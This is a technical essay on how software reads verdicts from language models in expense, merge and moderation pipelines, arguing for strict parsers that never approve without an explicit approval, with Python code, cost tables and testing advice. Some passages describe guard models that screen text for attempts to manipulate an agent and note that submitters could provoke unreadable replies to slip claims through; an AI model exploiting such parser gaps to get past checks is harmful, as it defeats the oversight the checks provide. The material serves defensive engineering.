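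The fifth reply is truncated, which is one of the cases the ticket set out to fix. The model wrote APPROVE, but the reply stopped before its list of findings. trusty-review makes the verdict stricter when the findings are serious, so a complete reply might have led to a different result.

The later checks can do little about approvals from the keyword search. The tool compares the verdict with a letter grade from the model, takes the stricter of the two, and then applies a minimum severity based on the findings. The keyword search returns neither a grade nor findings, so the program uses the default grade for an approval and has no findings to raise the severity. The parser logs a warning, but the 0.3.4 code sets no error on the result in this case. If that is unchanged, the web service in *trusty-review 0.4.0* logs the review as an ordinary completed one.

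The search has another fault, which doesn't cause approvals but can leave the review with no verdict. It counts bytes, and some characters, such as a curved apostrophe, take up several. If the search starts inside one of them, Rust panics, which crashes the running task.

Version 0.4.1 of trusty-review documents the same order of grade, verdict and severity, so these rules wouldn't catch the false approvals if its parser still has the keyword search. The review code also imports a function, `apply_coverage_floor`. Judging by the name, it may make the verdict stricter when a change has poor test coverage, which would catch some bad changes whatever the reply contained. Anyone who uses a later version can test its parser on the six replies.

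### Fail-safe defaults

The argument behind ticket #1241 is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included *fail-safe defaults* in their list of design principles for secure systems, meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly permits it.

Their reason is that people notice wrongful refusals more readily than wrongful approvals. A bug in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to shut out people who should get in, and they complain. When the mechanism lists exclusions instead, a bug tends to let in people who should be kept out, which can go unnoticed in normal use. Similarly, an employee whose expense claim is wrongly rejected is likely to complain, while a wrongly approved claim may go unnoticed.

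The principle also applies to individual lines of a parser. A test such as `decision == "approve"` requires explicit permission, whereas the fallback `"deny" not in text.lower()` checks only for an exclusion and permits everything else, including the empty reply that led to a paid claim in the earlier example. REV-130 also permitted whatever was not excluded, but for a whole program.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws maintained by MITRE, lists the opposite of this principle as CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". The entry covers products that respond to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options. A parser that can return undecided but returns approve when it cannot read a verdict fits this definition, because a more secure option was available.

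Readers can't tell from the term "fail-safe" what a program does when something fails. In trusty-review, a function called `fail_safe` returned APPROVE before the change and UNKNOWN after it. The security company Mend also uses the term to mean letting a request continue. A reviewer therefore has to read the code, and "fail open" and "fail closed" are clearer terms for documentation.

### Defaults in other libraries

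Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library provides a common interface to several guard models. Its wrappers for two of them fail closed, meaning they don't approve content when they can't read a required label. *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents a wrapper for a model that must end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. If the wrapper can't read either word, it returns `valid=False` and sets `parse_failure` to true. The wrapper in *WildGuard* reads separate labels for a user's request and the assistant's response. It fails closed if the request label is missing, or if it was judging a response and can't read the response's harm label. This prevents an unjudged response from being approved because the request was harmless.

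Both wrappers distinguish the two kinds of rejection, but only in the extra field. A program that checks only `valid` will report to the user that a message broke the rules even when the guard model gave no readable answer.

Mend's toolkit fails open by default when a *guardrail*, a check on a model's input or output, can't run. Mend's *Error handling* gives example causes such as a network error, a missing dependency or an invalid model name. The request can continue, and the result has `execution_failed` set to true and `enforcement_triggered` set to false. The stricter setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True` raises an exception instead.

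Mend's default is better than REV-130 in one respect: it lets the request through without recording that the check passed, so the application can still check `execution_failed` and respond. But the default treats brief and permanent failures alike. A network error may last a minute, while a misspelt model name makes the check fail on every request until someone corrects it. If no code reads `execution_failed`, the application can run for months without that guardrail and appear to work normally.

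In the agent software Zeph, the `zeph-sanitizer` package asks a guard model whether a text contains an attempt to manipulate the agent. The model has to answer SAFE or "UNSAFE:" with a reason. Users can choose whether a timeout or a failed call blocks the text. The code always flags an unrecognised reply as suspicious, whichever setting the user chose, although according to the comment at the top of the file, the setting governs these replies too.

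The code is more cautious than the comment, and the developers give a good reason next to the function. A broken format can itself be a sign that someone has manipulated the guard model. However, a flag blocks the text only if the user has set the action to "block" rather than "warn". Unrecognised replies are also counted as flagged texts, not as errors, so frequent format failures would look like a wave of attacks.

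In Zeph, the method `should_block` returns false when a call times out or fails. The caller has to check a second method, `error_should_block`, to apply the setting for whether the filter fails open or closed. If a developer calls only `should_block`, the filter fails open even when it is configured to fail closed.

### The case for failing open

REV-130 addresses a real problem. If a merge gate depends on a model and fails closed, a provider outage stops every developer in the company from merging. One of them may be trying to merge an urgent security fix, in which case failing closed makes the software less secure. Similarly, if a chat product fails closed when its guard model is unavailable, users' ordinary messages fail without explanation.

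A check that fails closed too often could also protect less than one that occasionally fails open, because people who often meet pointless blocks learn to get around them. They ask for administrator rights or approve held items without reading them, and they keep doing so when a block is justified.

Most of the first argument concerns outages, which differ from unreadable replies. An outage affects every request regardless of content, and people usually notice it. An unreadable reply is often related to the item under review, such as a medical receipt that triggers a filter or a comment field that confuses the model. If unreadable replies lead to approval, anyone who can cause one can get a claim approved without showing that it is valid. A company can therefore reasonably let work proceed during an outage and still hold items whose replies it can't read.

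Holding an item is also milder than denying it. If a named person can release held items by hand, an urgent fix can still go out, with a log entry of who approved it. A system that lets work proceed without a verdict can accurately record the change as "merged without review" instead of approved, so the team can review it once the provider has recovered. Failing open does little harm when the model's review only supplements other checks that can still stop a bad change.

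The argument from habit is harder to answer, since it depends on how often the check holds a claim. If it holds 0.5% of claims, a reviewer can give each one proper attention. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 417 of 1,000 Claude Sonnet 4.5 calls on medical passages gave no verdict. At that rate, reviewers would probably start approving everything, but failing open would leave two claims in five with no review from the model. With so many missing verdicts, the company needs a different prompt or model before it chooses a default.

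### What each default costs

A simple calculation shows when each option is cheaper. For a claim whose reply has no readable verdict, let *p* be the probability that the claim is invalid. Let *A* be the loss from approving an invalid claim, *D* the cost of denying a valid one, and *H* the cost of having a person decide. If the person always decides correctly and correct decisions cost nothing further, the expected costs are

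- approve: *p* × *A*
- deny: (1 − *p*) × *D*
- human review: *H*

Approving has a lower expected loss than denying when *p* is below *D* / (*A* + *D*). Human review has the lowest expected loss when *H* is smaller than the expected loss of either approving or denying. The table applies these rules to five cases with invented inputs, with the lowest expected loss in each row in bold.

| Case | *p* | *A* | *D* | *H* | Approve | Deny | Human review |
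|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner claim | 5% | €84 | €15 | €5 | **€4.20** | €14.25 | €5.00 |
| Dinner claim, unreadable replies mostly from odd receipts | 20% | €84 | €15 | €5 | €16.80 | €12.00 | **€5.00** |
| Hotel claim | 5% | €900 | €15 | €5 | €45.00 | €14.25 | **€5.00** |
| Chat message | 0.1% | €100 | €0.50 | €2 | **€0.10** | €0.50 | €2.00 |
| Chat message, users trying to break the guard model | 10% | €100 | €0.50 | €2 | €10.00 | **€0.45** | €2.00 |

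Each option is the best choice in at least one row, so no single default suits every system. Failing open is best when invalid items are rare and do little harm. Denying makes sense when a wrong denial does very little harm, as with a chat message that the user can rephrase. For payments of any size, human review is usually best, because a few minutes of someone's time cost less than either mistake.

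The result depends heavily on *p*, which is the hardest input to measure. The share of invalid claims among all claims is easy to measure, but *p* is the share among claims with unreadable replies. In the two dinner rows, raising *p* from 5% to 20% makes approval the most expensive option instead of the cheapest. The only way to measure *p* is to have people decide a sample of the claims with unreadable replies and count the invalid ones. This requires a record of which claims those were, which is lost if the pipeline logs them as approvals.

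Retrying before human review can cut the cost of review by about half. If a second call costs €0.01 and gives a correct verdict half the time, then retrying first and using human review only when there is still no readable verdict costs €0.01 + 0.5 × €5, or €2.51 per claim. That is cheaper than all three options for the first dinner claim. If the second verdict is sometimes wrong, those errors add to the cost.

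The workload of human review stays steady only while the queue is short. A company with 100,000 claims a month and 0.5% unreadable replies has 500 claims to review by hand, which takes about 42 hours a month at five minutes each. If the provider is down for one working day, about 4,800 claims arrive without a verdict, and reviewing them by hand would take 400 hours. Expense claims can wait until the model is available again. A merge gate or a live chat needs a separate rule for outages, because delay is the main harm there.

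With the inputs from the first row, paying a claim that has no readable verdict costs less than human review if the claim is below €100 (the €5 review cost divided by the 5% share of invalid claims). A company could reasonably pay all such claims below that limit, as long as it records them as undecided and checks some later. But employees may work out that a small claim with a blurred receipt always gets paid. If the share of invalid claims among those without a readable verdict then rises to 20%, the limit falls to €25.

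## Building a parser that approves only on an explicit approval

A strict parser recognises one form of approval and one form of denial, and records "undecided" for every other reply. The developer only has to specify what a correct reply looks like, rather than predict how a reply might go wrong. The replies and code below are invented examples unless the text names a source.

### What to ask for

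Strict parsing works best when the request already rules out most other forms. In this version, the company uses structured output with the following schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": {"type": "string"},
    "decision": {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["approve", "deny", "cannot_assess"]}
  },
  "required": ["reason", "decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
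}
```

The `enum` line lists the allowed values. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs tells developers to list every field under `required` and to set `additionalProperties` to false, which forbids any other fields.

The third label lets the model decline to give a verdict. According to the guide, a model always tries to fit the schema, so it may make up values when the input has nothing to do with the task. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence in that case. For a verdict, a separate label is safer than an empty field. The prompt should specify when to use the label, for example when the receipt is unreadable.

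OpenAI's models write fields in the schema's order, so if the reason comes first, a reply that stops early will usually lack a decision. There is less evidence that putting the reason first improves the decision. *PRIMEAPE* had twelve judges compare pairs of answers on five criteria and measured their agreement with people in macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight. Asking for a reason before each verdict raised the mean score by 1.4 points when one call covered all five criteria. It lowered the score by 1.5 points when each criterion had its own call, which is closer to how the expense reviewer works.

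### The procedure

1. Check the HTTP status and the stop reason before looking at the text. A filtered reply can contain ordinary text, as in an example from Anthropic where the text is just "Hello.." and only the stop reason shows a refusal.
2. Parse the whole text as one JSON object. Don't cut an object out of the surrounding prose, since it may be a quoted template, and don't repair a broken one, since the missing part may be a condition.
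3. Reject the reply if any field is unknown, missing or repeated. An unknown field such as `only_if` may limit the approval, and a repeated field may mean that the model changed its mind.
4. Read the decision from one fixed path, here the top-level field `decision`. A value from anywhere else may refer to a single check or an earlier claim.
5. Require the value to equal one of the labels exactly. "Disapprove" and "not approved" then cause no trouble, because neither equals `approve`.
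6. Record undecided for `cannot_assess` and for every reply that fails an earlier step, and keep the cause.
7. Retry a fixed number of times, and read each new reply by the same rules.
8. Pay only if the final value equals `approve`.

The first six steps fit in one function:

```python
import json

FIELDS = {"reason", "decision"}
LABELS = ("approve", "deny", "cannot_assess")

def unique_fields(pairs):
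    # json.loads calls this for every object, at any depth
    if len(pairs) != len({name for name, _ in pairs}):
        raise ValueError("repeated field")
    return dict(pairs)

def read_verdict(reply):
    # Step 1: the reply arrived, and the model finished it
    if reply.status != 200 or reply.stop_reason != "end_turn":
        return "undecided", "stop reason"
    # Step 2: the whole text is JSON (this also catches repeated fields)
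    try:
        data = json.loads(reply.text, object_pairs_hook=unique_fields)
    except (TypeError, ValueError, RecursionError):
        return "undecided", "bad JSON"
    # Step 3: one object with exactly the expected fields
    if not isinstance(data, dict) or set(data) != FIELDS:
        return "undecided", "wrong fields"
    # Steps 4 and 5: one path, and an exact match with a known label
    if data["decision"] not in LABELS:
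        return "undecided", "unknown label"
    # Step 6: the model declined
    if data["decision"] == "cannot_assess":
        return "undecided", "cannot assess"
    return data["decision"], "read"
```

The calling code handles retries and payment:

```python
def review(claim):
    for attempt in range(2):                    # step 7
        verdict, cause = read_verdict(ask_model(claim))
        log(claim, attempt, verdict, cause)
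        if verdict != "undecided" or cause == "cannot assess":
            break
    verdict = apply_rules(claim, verdict)       # see below
    if verdict == "approve":                    # step 8
        pay(claim)
    elif verdict == "deny":
        return_to_employee(claim)
    else:
        send_to_person(claim)
```

`ask_model` has to return the whole reply, including the status and stop reason. If it raises an exception, for example on a timeout, `review` ends before it reaches `pay`. The final `else` covers every value other than `approve` and `deny`, so if a developer later adds a fourth label, claims with that label go to a person by default.

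Step 8 compares the verdict with a named value because, with the shorter test `if read_verdict(reply):`, the program would pay every claim. The function returns a pair of strings, which is always truthy. Returning only the verdict wouldn't help, since "deny" and "undecided" are truthy too.

The loop doesn't retry after `cannot_assess`, because that label is a valid answer. Retrying until the reply is an approval or a rejection would defeat the label's purpose. The loop should also allow few attempts, since each one gives an unclear claim another chance of approval. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a code example from a company whose software runs multi-step jobs, allows three attempts but stops at once on errors that retrying can't fix, such as a request for a model that the provider has retired.

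### Four replies

The table shows what `read_verdict` returns for four replies.

| Stop reason | Text | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | `{"reason": "Dinner is under the limit.", "decision": "approve"}` | approve | read |
| `end_turn` | `I can't read the receipt, so {"reason": "Dinner is under the limit.", "decision": "approve"} doesn't apply.` | undecided | bad JSON |
| `end_turn` | `{"reason": "Under the limit, but from March.", "decision": "approve", "decision": "deny"}` | undecided | bad JSON |
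| `refusal` | `{"reason": "Dinner is under the limit.", "decision": "approve"}` | undecided | stop reason |

The first reply passes every step. On the second, `json.loads` fails at the first character, so the parser never treats the quoted object as a verdict. A parser that extracted the part in braces would have approved the claim.

In the third reply, `unique_fields` counts three fields but only two names. Without this check, Python would return a denial, which is probably the intended answer. But rejecting the reply requires only one more call, and the result then doesn't depend on how a parser handles repeated fields.

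The fourth reply has the same text as the first. A function that received only the text would have to approve it.

### What structured output guarantees

With structured output, most replies will pass steps 2 to 5, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a reply is guaranteed to match the schema only if it contains no refusal and the stop reason shows no interruption. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate `refusal` field, so for OpenAI replies, step 1 has to check that field as well as `finish_reason`.

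A reply can be incomplete even when its stop reason is normal. Developers can give the API their own stop tokens, strings at which the model stops writing. Reaching one produces the same `finish_reason` as a completed reply, according to a comment in the sample code of OpenAI's guide. Step 2 would catch an object left incomplete this way.

The guide lists not having to validate the format as a benefit for developers. Its TypeScript sample parses the reply and then labels the result `as Solution`, which tells the compiler what type to assume but checks nothing when the program runs. This works as long as the schema and the code agree. The guide recommends automated checks to keep them consistent, because one can change without the other. If the company added a label to its schema but didn't update the parser, `read_verdict` would return undecided with the cause "unknown label". Building the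 schema and `LABELS` from the same list is better still.

Verdicts that arrive through a function call need the same checks. Temporal forces Claude to submit its verdict by calling a function, and describes the result as always well formed. Anthropic promises this only for function calls with the option `strict: true`, and warns that Claude can otherwise produce invalid inputs. The function definition in Temporal's example doesn't set that option.

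None of these guarantees ensures that the decision is correct, as the high unsafe-acceptance rate of Gemma-2-2B under a schema suggested. *PRIMEAPE* found the same gap in a much stronger model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all five criteria in one call, the parser could read 100.0% of its verdicts, but only 68.8% matched the human choice, compared with 66.0% for always giving the most common answer. Some of the criteria were subjective, such as which answer reads more naturally, so a judge should do better at comparing a receipt with a spending limit, but a perfect format score would not show whether it does.

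### When the verdict and the reason disagree

A schema also can't make the decision agree with the reason. This reply has a valid form and passes every step of the parser:

`{"reason": "The receipt is from March, outside the 60-day limit.", "decision": "approve"}`

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they asked three small models which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. They told the models to give the decision on one line, then a short justification. Sometimes the decision line named one option and the justification supported the other.

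To resolve these conflicts, they added an *extractor*, a second model that reads the whole reply and returns the decision. They used Qwen2.5-7B, which was also one of the three models under study. An extractor can read replies that no list of patterns would cover, such as "I'd hesitate to approve this". But the prompts in the paper show how much an extractor may have to decide for itself:

- They tell the extractor to use the final explicit decision in the text. In the requested layout the decision comes first and the reasoning follows, so a remark in the reasoning could displace it.
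- If the text contains only reasoning, the extractor should infer the decision from it.
- The original prompts allowed "Tie" as an answer. The extractor can name one of the two options or return "indeterminate", so it has no way to report a tie as a tie.
- For households, the original prompt asked who was more vulnerable, whereas the extractor has to say who was selected for transitional housing. The answers probably agree in most cases, but the second question isn't the one that the model answered.

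Pokharel and colleagues describe the contradictions as occasional, and their description of the extractor doesn't include an error rate. A few misreadings matter little for their purpose because they sampled 40% of all possible pairs, about 97,000 comparisons for the 698 families in one dataset, and a random error in one comparison barely moves a family's place in the ranking. But an expense claim usually has only one verdict, so misreading it can release the money.

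*PRIMEAPE* used a language-inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to work out which answer a judge's reason favoured. The model agreed with human readers on 72% of 390 reasons, while two human readers agreed with each other on 92% of the reasons both had read. It did so badly in Yoruba that the researchers left the language out of this analysis. It also chose response A for all 13 human-written reasons stating that response B was best in every respect. A large language model would probably do much better than this small classifier, but any extractor needs testing on the kind of text it will read.

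An extractor model also returns text, which ordinary code then has to parse. If that code uses a keyword search, it can still produce false approvals.

A second model is safer as a check on approvals that the strict parser has already read. The program shows it the reason without the decision and asks which decision the reason supports. If the answer is anything but approve, the program changes the verdict to undecided. Mistakes by the second model can then make extra work for staff but can't release money. The reply about the March receipt would go to a person.

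This check would catch contradictions, but most bad decisions don't contain one. When a judge in *PRIMEAPE* disagreed with the human label, readers who saw only the judge's reason inferred the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human label 2% of the time. Most of the remaining reasons were too unclear to infer either. The check would therefore have caught at most 13% of the wrong verdicts. The share could be quite different for expense claims, because the judges in *PRIMEAPE* were comparing two answers, and a verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with a single annotator.

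### Rules that can only make a verdict stricter

Many conditions for payment don't need a model. The program already knows the amount, the date and whether it has a receipt on file, so it can check them itself after reading the verdict:

```python
def apply_rules(claim, verdict):
    if verdict != "approve":
        return verdict
    if claim.amount > 100 or claim.age_days > 60 or not claim.receipt:
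        return "undecided"
    return "approve"
```

The function can change an approval to undecided, but it can't change any other result to an approval, so a badly written rule can at worst cause an unnecessary review.

Temporal uses this design for content moderation. Claude classifies a message as safe, review or block, and then ordinary code checks it for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words. Any match changes the verdict to block, and a block verdict always stands. In the sample output, one message reads "Great product!" and includes an email address for a special deal. Claude classifies it as safe because it seems promotional but harmless, but the code changes the verdict to block because of the email address. The final record contains the rule's reason and Claude's original classification and reasoning, so an auditor can see that the two differed.

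The rules in this example search for words, a method that caused many of the errors described earlier. Here, though, a rule that finds a banned word inside a harmless one blocks a message that should have gone through, and the sender can complain.

The rules should use data that the program holds, not values from the model's reply. If the model misreads €840 as €84, a rule that uses the amount in the reply will check the wrong amount.

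Requiring a second judge to approve the claim also can't make the result more lenient, but two models tend to fail on the same cases. In *PRIMEAPE*, when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that the human annotator had rejected. A date check makes mistakes too, but there is no particular reason to expect them on the claims that confuse a model. It covers only part of the policy, though, because it can't judge whether a dinner had a business purpose.

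### What strictness costs

The main objection to a strict parser is that it discards good answers. *LLM-judge output parsing* measures this loss for MedVision, a benchmark in which models measure features in medical images, such as the size of a tumour. MedVision's standard parser accepts an answer only between a pair of answer tags, so a model that puts the right numbers in bold text or a LaTeX box gets no credit. The project had another model, Gemma 4 31B, reread the replies of 18 models to find answers written in other forms.

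| Task | Replies | Read by strict parser | Read with the second model's help | Share of rejected replies recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or lesion size | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% | 55% |
| Angle or distance | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% | 62% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% | 76% |

The two middle percentages, which MedVision calls "success", measure how often the parser found an answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The last column is derived from them. For Llama-3.2-11B on tumours and lesions, the share of replies in which the parser found an answer rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. Anyone who relied on the strict figure of 14.5% would have concluded that the model could hardly do the task, when it had mostly failed to use the tags.

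MedVision never shows the second model the image or the correct answer, so the model can't favour correct replies. The model has to quote the passage that contains the answer. The program then finds that passage in the original reply and reads the numbers from it, so the model can't invent a number. The model can add only answers that the strict parser missed, and it can't change any that the parser had already read.

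These precautions suit a benchmark much better than a payment system. Finding the quoted passage in the reply is strong evidence for a number like 407.02, which a model would rarely write without having measured something, but weak evidence for an approval, because "I can't approve this" also contains the word "approve". The rule about adding answers protects the published benchmark figures, but in expense review the added answers would include approvals that the strict parser could not read. MedVision also warns that the second model's output can vary between runs on the same hardware, even without random sampling. A company might then be unable to reproduce the reading that led to a payment.

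Whether a parser should try to recover an answer from an unclear reply depends on how the answer will be used. Recovery makes sense for a benchmark, which estimates a model's ability from thousands of replies. An occasional misreading changes the estimate very little, while counting unreadable answers as wrong biases it, particularly against models that ignore the format. Researchers can also save the replies and correct the score later. But a payment depends on a single reply, and the company may not get the money back, so the parser should require an explicit approval. The company can still use a lenient parser offline to learn how many undecided replies contained a verdict, as long as the result never reaches `pay`.

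If the model ignored the format as often as Llama-3.2-11B did, a strict parser would send about 85% of claims to a person, which would be unworkable. Changing the request or the model would fix this. MedVision's models had to produce the tags without help, whereas structured output would prevent most deviations from the format.

If structured output isn't available, the parser can accept some variation in form without guessing at the decision. *PRIMEAPE* takes this approach. When its judges covered all five criteria in one call, 76.9% of their replies followed the requested format exactly, but the parser could read 90.5% of the expected verdicts. With one criterion per call, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the format exactly in 72.9% of replies but gave a readable verdict in 99.8%.

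The parser accepts "Response A" for "A", translated names for the criteria, and a list of options followed by a choice, such as "A/B/Tie: B". It rejects a list without a choice and any reply longer than 10,000 characters. A reason that follows a verdict can't override the verdict. Unlike the extractor in *Can LLMs Rank?*, the parser never infers a verdict from reasoning alone.

Before allowing a variation in the expense parser, a developer can apply a similar test by checking whether it could cause a reply that doesn't approve to be parsed as an approval. Ignoring capital letters passes, since "Approve" in the decision field means the same as "approve". Removing a code fence that surrounds the entire reply also passes, but searching the text for "approve" fails.

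A strict parser can still cost more than it saves. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims a month, 500 replies were out of format. The loose parser read 300 of them correctly and approved 100 by mistake. Suppose it left the other 100 undecided. A strict parser would send 400 more claims to a retry and then, if necessary, to a person, at about €2.51 each, or roughly €1,000 a month. If 5% of the falsely approved claims are invalid and each is worth €84, the false approvals cost €420, which is less than the extra checking. They cost more than the checking if 20% are invalid (€1,680), or if 5% are invalid but the claims are hotel claims of €900 (€4,500).

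For small claims that are nearly always valid, the loose parser may therefore be cheaper than having a person review every unreadable reply. But a company with a strict parser can also avoid that cost by paying small undecided claims, as described earlier, and it will know which claims it paid without a verdict.

### The robustness principle

Programmers may feel that a strict parser goes against good practice, because a well-known rule of Internet design, the *robustness principle*, is to be "conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Jon Postel wrote an early form of it into the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol because people might interpret the specification differently, even though it was meant to be explicit.

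Under a later version of the principle, from 1996, programs should tolerate faulty input but discard it silently when in doubt. Even this version doesn't call for a program to act on a guess. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) notes that under some readings, a program should go further and process a faulty message according to the sender's "inferred intent". A keyword fallback does this when it looks for an approval in a reply that broke the format.

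"Maintaining Robust Protocols" (RFC 9413) argues that tolerating unexpected input is no longer the best practice in all cases. When programs accept a faulty message, its sender has no reason to fix the fault. Other programs then have to accept it too, and over time the fault becomes part of the standard. The paper describes two stable outcomes. If most programs are strict, new ones have to follow the specification to work, but if most are tolerant, new ones have to tolerate the same faults. Fallback cascades grow in a similar way. Each fallback hides a format error that might have led someone to correct the prompt, and whoever rewrites the parser later has to keep all the old fallbacks.

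Thomson and Schinazi recommend raising an error instead, so that someone notices and fixes the fault. They also object to silently discarding faulty input, which is why `read_verdict` returns a cause along with undecided. The danger is greatest, they write, where security depends on both sides agreeing about what a message means, as it did in the CouchDB flaw. *Flexible Anonymous Network* (2019) also describes research showing that malicious relays in the Tor anonymity network could exploit its tolerance of unexpected messages to pass information to each other.

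Thomson and Schinazi's argument covers only Internet protocols whose software people can update. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, reported that approval among its members was "broad but not unanimous" because some people in the field doubted that the advice applied so widely.

An expense reviewer meets the condition about updates more easily than most protocols do, because one company controls the prompt, the schema and the parser and can change all three in a day. But the company doesn't control the model, and the model won't learn from a rejected reply. Strictness improves the system only if a developer reads the recorded causes of rejection and changes the request.

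People can also ignore rules that are too strict. Thomson and Schinazi give the example of BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other which routes they offer. Its standard required a network to reset the whole connection after an invalid update. Many operators didn't follow this rule, and their equipment often treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard allowed this practice and set precise rules for it. If a parser stopped the whole program at every malformed reply, programmers would probably write a similar workaround, and the quickest one to write is a default of `True`. Returning undecided instead affects only the claim whose reply the parser couldn't read.

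## Testing the parser and monitoring it in use

A parser with a dangerous fallback can pass a test suite that runs every line of its code. The parser below reads the `decision` field from the expense reviewer's JSON. If that fails, it searches the text for the field and then for the word "approve", and it denies the claim if it finds neither. The code, replies and figures are invented unless the text names a source.

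```python
def read_decision(text):
    try:
        return json.loads(text)["decision"]
    except (ValueError, KeyError, TypeError):
        pass
    found = re.search(r'"decision":\s*"(\w+)"', text)
    if found:
        return found.group(1)
    if "approve" in text.lower():
        return "approve"
    return "deny"
```

def test_read_decision():
    assert read_decision('{"decision": "approve"}') == "approve"
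    assert read_decision('{"decision": "deny"}') == "deny"
    assert read_decision('My review: {"decision": "deny"}') == "deny"
    assert read_decision("I approve this claim.") == "approve"
    assert read_decision("No receipt, so I deny it.") == "deny"
```

All five assertions pass and together run every line and branch, so a coverage tool would report 100%. But the parser still approves "I can't approve this without a receipt." Coverage measures only whether a line ran, and the suite runs the keyword search only on a sentence it handles correctly.

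### Why ordinary tests miss the bug

Tests of a decision pipeline seldom call the model, because calls cost money and the replies vary. They use a *mock*, a stand-in that returns a fixed reply. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends mocks because they make a model's behaviour reproducible. But a test that replaces the model can't reveal a mismatch between the code and the model's real output. *LIDL* (2026), which is about locating faults between code and model, lists a mismatched output schema among them.

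Suppose a colleague edits the prompt so that the model returns `verdict` instead of `decision`. The mocks still return `decision`, so every test passes. In production, every reply now goes to the fallbacks, and `read_decision` approves this one because of the word in the reason:

`{"verdict": "deny", "reason": "Can't approve without a receipt."}`

Coding agents also write mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents had worked on mocks in 68% of the repositories where they had worked on tests. This figure covers mocks of every kind, so it doesn't show how many stand in for a language model.

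Tests that call the real model are a weak check on the fallbacks, because the fallbacks rarely run. If 0.5% of replies are out of format, a test run with 100 claims has a 61% chance of never reaching a fallback (0.995^100).

The person who writes a fallback usually also writes its tests, using the replies that prompted the fallback as examples. LangChain's tests for its yes-or-no parser, reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *test_boolean_parser.py*, include the "NOW" reply but no refusals.

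A false approval also looks like success. A test that files a valid claim and checks that the money arrives will pass whichever line of code returned the approval. The program doesn't crash, so there is no error to log. *Defining and Detecting the Defects of the Large Language Model-based Autonomous Agents* (2024) makes the same point about logical flaws in agents, which may cause wrong behaviour without any runtime error.

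Finally, a test suite that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next, which may word its refusals differently. The model can change even when the code doesn't. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) ran a code-analysis tool on 692 open-source projects and found that 55% called a model by an alias such as `gpt-4o`, which the provider can point to a newer version. Tests that run only when a developer changes the code won't run when the provider makes that switch.

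### Studies of faulty error handling

Fallbacks are error-handling code, which programmers tested poorly long before language models. Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed data systems in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014). In 48 of these failures, all or most users lost access or data. Of those 48, 92% were caused by mishandling an error that the software had already signalled, and 58% involved a fault that simple tests of the error handlers could have revealed.

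Some of the handlers were empty or only wrote a log message, and others caught too many kinds of error. In the file system HDFS, developers meant one handler to shut down a storage node only if its software version was wrong, but it caught every kind of error, so a glitch in the central server brought down all the storage nodes. The `except Exception` in the earlier expense parsers is just as broad and treats a refusal, a truncated reply and a misspelt variable name alike.

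These figures support testing fallbacks, but they don't show how often fallbacks cause false approvals. A false approval is an incorrect result, and only one of the 44 incorrect results in the sample was among the 48 worst failures. Error handling played a part in 25% of the milder failures. The faults were also easier to trigger than a parser's. Running each line of the error handler once would have exposed the fault in 23% of the worst failures, and none of the 198 failures depended on specific values in users' data. A keyword fallback reads many replies correctly, so a test has to include replies with wording that it misreads.

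More recent studies confirm that reading a model's output is a common source of faults. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, studied 100 open-source applications as they stood in May 2024 and found incompatible output formats in 26. One of them, h2oGPT, needed JSON but sometimes got another notation, which crashed the decoding step. Even when decoding worked, missing fields could make the program misbehave. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, labelled 1,268 posts and code samples about bugs in agents and classified parsing bugs as a separate type.

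Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found that 44% of the projects they studied expected structured data from a model without enforcing a structure. In a hand-labelled sample, 26 of the detection tool's 30 reports of this fault were correct, and it missed eight cases. The researchers list "silent truncation that passes as success" among the risks. A project without an enforced structure doesn't necessarily have a lenient parser, but it depends much more on its parser.

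None of these classifications separates false approvals from other parsing faults, so the frequency of false approvals in real software is unknown. The 2024 study of agent defects defines a parsing defect as a lack of fault tolerance, and gives the example of a LangChain agent that stopped when it couldn't parse a reply. More tolerant code would prevent the crash, but if it guesses at a verdict, it can introduce false approvals, which don't appear in crash reports.

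### How many replies a person would have to read

Reading decisions at random is a poor way to find a rare error. If a share *r* of replies lead to false approvals, and they occur independently, then the chance of finding none among *n* replies is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

For *r* = 0.1% and *n* = 200, this gives the 82% from the first section. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader has to bring this probability down to 5%, which takes

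*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3 / *r*,

or about 3,000 replies.

By the same formula, an auditor who reads 200 decisions and finds no false approvals can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.5%. A company that makes 100,000 decisions a month could still have nearly 1,500 false approvals each month.

Trying a system by hand has the same weakness. If the system falsely approves 0.1% of claims, a developer who tries 30 has a 97% chance of seeing no false approval. In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and Stuart-Verner (2025) read 99 reports by students who had built applications on language models, and found that this kind of exploratory testing was common, along with unit tests and repeated changes to the prompt.

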